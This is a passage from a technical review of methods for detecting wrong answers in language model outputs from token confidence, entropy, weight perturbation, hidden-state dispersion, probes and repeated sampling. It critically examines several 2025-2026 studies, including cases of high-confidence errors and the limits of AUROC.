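Quantiles ignore the order of the tokens, which could matter in a long reasoning trace. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a detector called NeuralConf on the sequence of token confidences. Its input is up to the last 2,048 values of DeepConf's token confidence score in a trace. It has no access to the question, the text, the final answer or the model's hidden states.

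NeuralConf is a small convolutional network that learns patterns in runs of neighbouring values and combines them into one score. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B write 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They trained NeuralConf on the traces for 600 questions, with each trace labelled only by whether its final answer was right, and tested it on the traces for 300 others. They kept all traces of a question in the same group, so NeuralConf couldn't succeed by memorising how confident the model was on particular questions.

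They then varied how much of the trace the detector received, from the last four tokens to the last 2,048. AUROC generally rose with length on all three benchmarks before levelling off. At every length, NeuralConf outperformed a simple confidence score computed from the same stretch of the trace. That score often stopped improving at moderate lengths and sometimes got worse. Liu and colleagues plot these AUROCs without stating their values.

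Liu and colleagues also compared NeuralConf with a score based on the lowest-confidence 10% of windows. They always computed this score over the whole trace, and they varied the window size from 4 to 2,048 tokens. Even at its best window size, the score had a lower AUROC than NeuralConf with the last 2,048 tokens. Since NeuralConf used no more of the trace, its advantage must come from how it uses the tokens. The window score's AUROC fell as the windows grew from short to moderate lengths, then rose again, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiment it peaked at or near 128 tokens.

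A detector that received only 64 consecutive tokens generally did better when they came from near the end of the trace. Tokens from the end were also generally more informative than the same number from the beginning. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' voting results, in which the final 2,048 tokens did best on average, but not with Kim and colleagues' results, in which the final stretch did worst.

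NeuralConf may succeed partly by detecting trace length. If a trace has fewer than 2,048 tokens, the input includes its opening, which the network could learn to treat as a sign that the trace is short. Zhu and colleagues found that the same language model's wrong traces have many more steps than its right ones. Liu and colleagues don't report how well trace length alone predicts errors.

The practical benefit was small. Liu and colleagues used each score to weight the votes of 128 traces per question. For the two simpler scores, the table shows the version that discards the least confident 10% of traces before voting.

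| Voting method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Lowest 10% of windows | 93.7% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Final 2,048 tokens | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

With 300 test questions, NeuralConf's lead over the best alternative is about one question on each benchmark.

On ReClor, a harder multiple-choice benchmark, longer inputs helped much less. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, NeuralConf was only modestly better than chance at any length. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was much higher but nearly the same at almost all lengths. The last few tokens of the trace were therefore nearly as useful as the last 2,048, which supports the idea that a few tokens can be enough if they are chosen by position.

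### The distribution of entropies

Training on graded answers gives NeuralConf an advantage that simple scores lack. Villani and colleagues offer a test without this advantage, because one version of their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) needs no grades. They pool the token entropies of many responses into a reference distribution, F, where F(h) is the share of tokens with an entropy of at most h. The score of a new response is:

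CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

If the mean token entropy of a response is higher than the entropy of 70% of the reference tokens, and its maximum token entropy is higher than that of 98% of them, the score is √(0.70 × 0.98) = 0.83. The supervised version builds F from correct responses only, while the unsupervised version uses all responses.

They tested CES with ten models on eight datasets, using 500 responses for most of the 80 combinations. Its median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for perplexity. The following averages over the ten models show where CES helped.

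| Dataset | CES, unsupervised | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 0.643 | 0.630 |
| SVAMP, short mathematics problems | 0.704 | 0.693 |
| CoQA | 0.654 | 0.645 |
| TriviaQA | 0.693 | 0.685 |
| BioASQ | 0.636 | 0.630 |
| Natural Questions | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| SQuAD | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| GSM8K | 0.629 | 0.630 |

CES did no better than perplexity on the last three datasets, and its largest average gain was 0.013. Perplexity and mean entropy have the same AUROC to three decimals in all 80 combinations. This is very unlikely for two different quantities, so the perplexity column may contain mean entropy.

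The small gains aren't surprising, because the second factor in CES, F(maximum entropy), hardly varies. For a response of 50 tokens with typical entropies, it averages 50/51, or about 0.98. CES then ranks responses almost entirely by their mean entropy.

Villani and colleagues argue more generally that the shape of the distribution carries information beyond its mean. They compared the token entropies of right and wrong responses with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The difference was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 combinations, and in all 80 when they first subtracted the means.

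This conclusion is too strong. Suppose 60% of the tokens have an entropy of 0 in both groups, but the mean is 0.20 for right responses and 0.24 for wrong ones. Subtracting the means moves the zeros to −0.20 in one group and −0.24 in the other, which creates a gap of 0.60 between the cumulative distributions. The test then shows that one distribution isn't a shifted copy of the other. That is nearly inevitable when entropies can't be negative and many are close to zero, and it doesn't mean that the shape would help a detector that already uses the mean.

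Villani and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a detector, comparing all the entropies in a response with the reference distribution. Its median AUROC was only 0.555 with the supervised reference and 0.526 with the unsupervised one. They attribute this to short responses, which have too few tokens. Another likely reason is that the test flags any deviation from the reference, including responses that are unusually confident.

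They also tried 44 ways of combining the mean, maximum, median and quartiles. Combining the mean with the maximum gave the best average rank, so the median and lower quartile, which depend more on the confident tokens, didn't improve on it.

### Perturbing the model's weights

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, also avoid training on graded answers, but they measure each token's uncertainty differently. They add small random noise to the weights of the model's attention layers several times and compare the resulting next-token probabilities. If the prediction changes a lot when the weights change slightly, the model presumably hasn't learned it well.

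The noise has a simple structure that keeps the computation cheap. TokUR splits a weight matrix W₀ into directions ordered by how strongly they affect the output, takes the few strongest as the columns of a matrix U′, and adds noise only along those:

W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

The entries of ε are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. The unperturbed model still generates the response, so the noise affects only the uncertainty estimate.

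TokUR calculates three quantities at each token. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the perturbed models' average prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of their individual predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty. LogTokU uses the same names for quantities that it calculates from the size of the logits. The table gives TokUR's values for two perturbed models and two candidate tokens.

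| First model | Second model | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Ideally, a model would produce the first row when both candidates are acceptable, as for a question like "Name a city in the UK?" The second row suggests that the model lacks the information to answer. The entropy of the average prediction is the same in both rows.

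Zhang and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a response by summing the epistemic uncertainty of all its tokens. They report that this sum identified wrong solutions better than their baselines on three mathematics benchmarks. It also helped to select good solutions from several candidates and improved accuracy when they used it to guide the model's reasoning.

These results favour measuring epistemic uncertainty, but they don't show that summing it over tokens is the best way to combine it. Zhang and colleagues justify the sum by proving that its average over many responses to a question equals the model's uncertainty about that question. But a detector has to judge individual responses, and the proof doesn't show that the sum ranks them better than a mean or a top-K score would. The sum may also do well on mathematics partly because it tends to rise with response length.

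### Dispersion across the layers

A model processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new hidden state. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, assume that these states are more spread out when the model is uncertain. Their method, SIVR, calculates three numbers for each token:

- generalised variance, which measures the volume over which the hidden states spread
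- circular variance, which measures how much their directions differ
- token entropy

Circular variance is one minus the length of the average of the states, after scaling each to length 1. It is 0 if all the states point the same way and 0.29 for two states at right angles. SIVR combines the three numbers with a compressed version of the hidden states and feeds the whole sequence, in order, to a small transformer trained on graded responses.

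Over 12 datasets and three models, SIVR had an average AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.764 for the best competing method, which also learns from graded responses, and 0.662 for perplexity. Perplexity uses neither graded responses nor hidden states, so a fairer baseline is SAPLMA, an older probe that uses both, as SIVR does, but only looks at the final token. The table shows averages for Llama-3.2-3B over the eight datasets where Srey and colleagues list every variant separately.

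| Input to the detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity, no training | 0.635 |
| Hidden state of the final token (SAPLMA) | 0.719 |
| Hidden states of all tokens | 0.722 |
| Generalised and circular variance of all tokens | 0.748 |
| The same plus token entropy | 0.756 |
| All SIVR inputs, with a recurrent network | 0.701 |
| All SIVR inputs, with a transformer | 0.756 |

The second and third rows are the closest to a direct test of keeping every token, and they differ by only 0.003. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap is larger, 0.764 against 0.729, but half of it comes from the fact-checking dataset FEVER. The comparison is still imperfect because the two detectors use different kinds of classifier, and that choice can matter more than the number of tokens. With all of SIVR's inputs, a recurrent network, which reads the tokens one at a time, did worse than the probe on the final token.

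SIVR's gain over SAPLMA therefore seems to come mostly from measuring dispersion. Srey and colleagues' ablations change the inputs and the classifier but not the number of tokens. A direct test would be to train the same classifier twice, once on the dispersion of all tokens and once on the dispersion of the few most uncertain tokens.

On TriviaQA, part of the gain may also come from the grader. With Llama-3.2-3B, SIVR's AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.779 for SAPLMA. Srey and colleagues count an answer as correct only if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.7, so any answer twice as long as the reference is marked wrong. A detector that receives the whole sequence can easily learn to flag long answers. On the longest group of answers, SIVR's AUROC was 0.994.

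Srey and colleagues use the false statement that Praia is a city in Portugal to argue for using the full sequence. Generalised variance starts high, settles and then spikes at "Portugal", a pattern that a mean or the final token's value would obscure. However, a score that picks out the largest values might also catch this spike. SIVR itself tends to miss errors confined to one decisive token when the rest of the response is fluent, much as averaging dilutes the signal from such errors. It also wrongly flags some correct answers that contain rare names or technical terms.

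### Transfer to new tasks

Srey and colleagues also trained detectors on one task and tested them on another, using responses from Ministral-8B. The table shows averages over seven question-answering and mathematics datasets. Perplexity needs no training, so its figure is the same in both columns.

| Detector | Trained on the same task | Trained on another task |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of all tokens | 0.712 | 0.494 |
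| Dispersion and entropy of all tokens | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| SIVR | 0.733 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.644 | 0.644 |

The detector that uses only hidden states fell to chance on new tasks. Dispersion transferred better, but adding hidden states to it made the transfer worse, probably because they contain a lot of information specific to the training task. Every trained detector did worse than perplexity on tasks it hadn't trained on, so much of what these detectors learn from the full sequence seems to be specific to one task. Without graded examples from the task at hand, perplexity, which simply averages over the whole response, was the better choice.

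## Errors made with high confidence

Almost every score so far depends on the model being uncertain somewhere in a wrong answer, but models are sometimes confident throughout one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. It answered "J.K. Rowling", the book's author, and gave the first token of the name a probability of 0.99. In another setting it correctly answered "Scholastic Inc", the American publisher.

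Suppose the four tokens of the wrong answer have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, and those of the right answer have 0.60, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97. (Only the first 0.99 is a measured figure.)

| Score | "J.K. Rowling" (wrong) | "Scholastic Inc" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Top-K score, K = 1 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Top-K score, K = 2 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Whole-response mean | 0.01 | 0.17 |

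The wrong answer looks safer on every score. None of its tokens has a surprisal above about 0.02, so no average of them can exceed that, whatever the value of K or the weighting. Discarding confident tokens can't help either, because none of the tokens is uncertain. To flag this answer, a detector would need a threshold so low that it would also flag most right answers.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

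Simhi and colleagues looked for confident errors that a lack of knowledge can't explain. They selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly in repeated attempts, then asked them again in two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob, who only needs to pass a test, answers questions from the cleverer Alice. In these settings, the models got roughly 2% to 20% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and dataset.

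The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. To compute semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning and measured how evenly the answers were spread over the groups. The entropy is zero if all ten mean the same thing. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the threshold.

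Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant, made the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. After instruction tuning, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

Some errors will fall on the wrong side of any threshold unless the two groups separate perfectly, so these rates alone don't establish a distinct kind of error. The recurrence of the same confident errors is better evidence. Mistral-Instruct made a confident error in both settings on 36% of the TriviaQA questions where it made one in either, compared with 8% for random sets of errors and 14% for its least certain errors. For the base model, the figures were 28%, 5% and 23%, so its confident errors were only slightly more likely to recur than its least certain ones.

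The rates probably overstate the problem for token scores. "Certain" is relative to the threshold, and one of the published examples has a first-token probability of only 0.31 (a surprisal of 1.17), which a top-K score might well detect. Two of the six examples also seem to be correct answers. "Species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area, although the dataset expects "biodiversity", and Molly Parker did play the mother in the 2018 remake of *Lost in Space*. In the other setting, some errors may occur because the model is playing Bob, who is meant to be a not very good student.

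However, Simhi and colleagues found that later tokens often had high probabilities whether or not the answer was correct. Checking tokens after the first would therefore probably not catch many more of these errors, though they didn't test the minimum token probability over the whole answer.

The follow-up *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of confident errors despite knowledge at 9% to 43%. To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers altered the models' internal activations to steer them towards correct answers. This reduced errors by up to 22% where the model had seemed to know the answer, and by less than 8% where it hadn't. Models can also be confidently wrong about things they don't know, for example because they memorised a false statement in training. The 9% to 43% range excludes those errors, so it doesn't estimate the share of all wrong answers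 that are confident.

### Token entropy over single claims

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, tested token entropy on single claims within longer responses. Qwen3-14B answered 20,000 prompts, including trivia questions, requests for biographies and "why" questions from Reddit. Claude Opus 4.6 split each response into claims and marked the span of text that expressed each one. The researchers then sampled 20 more responses to each prompt, and Claude judged whether each sample supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label for a claim is:

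u = contradicting samples / (supporting samples + contradicting samples)

If 12 samples support a claim, three contradict it and five don't mention it, u is 3/15, or 0.2. The researchers averaged token entropy over each span and tested how well this average predicted whether u was at least 0.5. The AUROC was 0.603 for Qwen3-14B and between 0.569 and 0.592 for four other models. The average's rank correlation with u was only about 0.1 for all five.

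Token entropy therefore had a weak positive correlation with the labels. The negative correlations in the paper are for two other methods, INSIDE (−0.331) and KLE (−0.145), which score whole responses. Zhang and colleagues say both methods add up the improbability of individual tokens, so that rare but correct tokens, such as dates, names and technical terms, make true claims look uncertain. Their example is "born in 1879 in Ulm".

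This explanation doesn't fit the researchers' description of the two methods, in which both compare sampled responses with one another. They rule out an implementation fault, but a similarity score read with the wrong sign would produce the same pattern. Reversing the sign of INSIDE's scores would change its AUROC from 0.315 to 0.685.

The explanation could still apply to token entropy, but it does not distinguish words that are rare in general from words that are improbable in context. "Ulm" is a rare word, yet a model that knows where Einstein was born will give it a high probability after "Einstein was born in". A correct name is improbable mainly when the model could have given a different fact next, as in Fadeeva and colleagues' biographies. In a short answer, the question determines which fact comes next, so rare but correct tokens should do less harm there, unless the question has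 several right answers.

Zhang and colleagues' data can't be used to test this, since even their TriviaQA responses average 81 words. Other studies' results are mostly consistent with it. Perplexity did well in Cao and colleagues' tests on short TriviaQA answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs for mean surprisal on TriviaQA of 0.504 to 0.783 across four models. The relationship can disappear on short answers, but neither study found it reversed.

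The labels also put token entropy at a disadvantage, because they measure disagreement between samples rather than truth. Zhang and colleagues had five people check 2,000 claims from Qwen3-14B against outside sources, and 18.6% were false. The table shows the share of false claims that remains after a detector rejects the most uncertain claims. SelfCheckGPT compares a response with other samples, and SPANUQ is a probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on the model's hidden states to predict u.

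| Score | AUROC against u | False, keeping 80% | False, keeping 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.808 | 16.1% | 12.9% |
| SPANUQ | 0.939 | 10.5% | 6.3% |

SelfCheckGPT performs much better than token entropy when the labels come from sampling, but slightly worse when people judge the claims. It gives every claim in a response the same score, which may also lower its performance. Token entropy is therefore a weak but not useless signal for single claims.

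### What repeated sampling misses

Repeated sampling can catch an error even when the model is confident in every token, provided its answers vary between attempts. It fails when the model repeats the same mistake. We calculate from the human judgments in *SPANUQ* that about 39% of the false claims had a u below 0.5, meaning that most samples that addressed the claim supported it. About 24% had a u below 0.2.

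In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that neither sampling nor token scores detect. They used seven datasets, including trivia, financial documents and photographs of handwritten cheques, and in most tests sampled ten responses per question. Semantic entropy is zero when all samples have the same meaning. Among questions with wrong answers, the share where this happened ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

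The paper's token score averages entropy over whole responses and adds the variance of mean log-probability between samples. It is confusingly named TopK, where K is the number of candidate next tokens. When all samples agreed, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers had a lower token score than the median right answer, depending on the dataset. An uninformative score would give 50%. The token score therefore detects some errors that semantic entropy misses, but it does not help on at least one dataset.

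The table shows AUROCs for GPT-5.4. CoCoA multiplies the answer's summed surprisal by how much the answer differs in meaning from the other samples. The combined classifier uses semantic and token features and is trained on graded answers.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Token score | CoCoA | Combined classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.713 |
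| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.611 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.516 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.678 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.802 |

For GPT-5.4, the token score doesn't really measure uncertainty at individual tokens. OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate per position, so the entropy part is zero and only the variance between samples remains. The score does show that the model's confidence can differ informatively between samples with the same meaning.

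Some version of the combined classifier had the best or tied-best AUROC in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.05 of the best in 20. No dataset has more than 200 graded examples, and on every dataset the top method's confidence interval overlaps another method's. Pawar and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere and that both signals can miss an error the model repeats with high token confidence.

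### What probes add

A probe can use information that never reaches the output probabilities. SPANUQ is a poor test of this because its training labels come from sampling. If the model makes the same false claim in every sample, the label is zero, and the probe is trained to predict zero uncertainty for that claim. The probe can also miss disagreement that sampling finds. It gave an uncertainty of only 0.09 to the claim "Kennedy sent federal troops", which had a u of 0.71.

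Phillips and colleagues instead trained a probe on whether answers were right. It reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model begins to answer. They compared it with mean surprisal and semantic entropy on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, and also combined it with semantic entropy by logistic regression. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | Mean surprisal | Semantic entropy | Probe | Semantic entropy and probe |
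|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe gave these answers a range of risk scores, which were often higher for the wrong ones. This is good evidence that a hidden state can reveal some errors that the model repeats in every sample. But adding the probe made detection slightly worse for Llama and Ministral. On a set of hard medical questions, the probe's AUROC for Ministral was only 0.569.

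Simhi and colleagues trained the probes in *HACK* specifically on confident errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but these probes beat general methods by only 1% to 5%. Probes may do even worse when the model has learned a falsehood, because its hidden state could then be similar to when it knows the answer. All these probes need labelled examples, and in Srey and colleagues' tests, trained detectors did worse than perplexity on new tasks.

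### What AUROC hides

A detector can be useful even if it misses every confident error, but its AUROC doesn't show whether it misses them. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and two detectors rank them from most to least uncertain. Detector A puts 80 wrong answers first, then all the right answers, then the other 20 wrong ones. Detector B puts 20 right answers first, then all the wrong ones, then the other 80 right ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.8, but only A ranks some wrong answers as less uncertain than every right answer.

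| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wrong answers caught without a false alarm | 80 | 0 |
| Lowest possible error rate among accepted answers | 17% | 0% |
| Right answers accepted at that error rate | 100 | 80 |

Like a token score, Detector A misses confident errors, and the 20 it misses are the model's most confident answers. It would still be useful to someone with limited time for checking, because its first 80 warnings are all correct. If the system withholds those 80 answers, the error rate falls from 50% to 17%. No threshold can lower it further, because a stricter one would discard right answers and keep the 20 confident errors. Detector A is therefore inadequate for an application that can tolerate only 5% errors, though Detector B works well there.

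Phillips and colleagues found such a floor with Ministral on BioASQ's biomedical questions. Mean surprisal, semantic entropy and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy couldn't bring the error rate below 15% unless the system refused almost every question. Adding the correctness probe lowered the floor.

They also tested how well a system keeps to a chosen error rate. They set each threshold on 150 questions so that the error rate among accepted answers was no higher than a target, then measured the actual rate on 150 others. The table gives the average gap between the target and actual rates on TriviaQA, in percentage points, for targets from 5% to 30%.

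| Model | Mean surprisal | Semantic entropy | Probe | Semantic entropy and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.7 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.0 | 21.5 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

For Gemma, semantic entropy and the probe have the same AUROC, 0.752, but semantic entropy misses the target by about three times as much. For Qwen, adding the probe to semantic entropy raises the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 but increases the distance from the target. Mean surprisal is unusable for three of the models at these targets, but for Ministral it performs about as well as methods that need much more compute.

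These gaps are rough estimates. The standard deviation for semantic entropy with Gemma is 14.9 points, so that method's disadvantage could be partly due to chance. If a system accepts only 40 of the 150 test questions, one error changes the error rate by 2.5 points. A system also scores worse on this measure if it makes fewer errors than the target allows.

Pawar and colleagues studied the other end of the ranking, where a detector is allowed few false alarms. On AmbigQA, their token score caught the most errors when they allowed false alarms on 1% to 3% of correct answers, and CoCoA caught the most at higher limits. But each test group contains at most 40 answers, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and one unusual correct answer can change which method does best. Neither their study nor the one by Phillips and colleagues includes a score that keeps only the most uncertain tokens, so it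 is unknown how such a score compares with the whole-response mean at a strict threshold.
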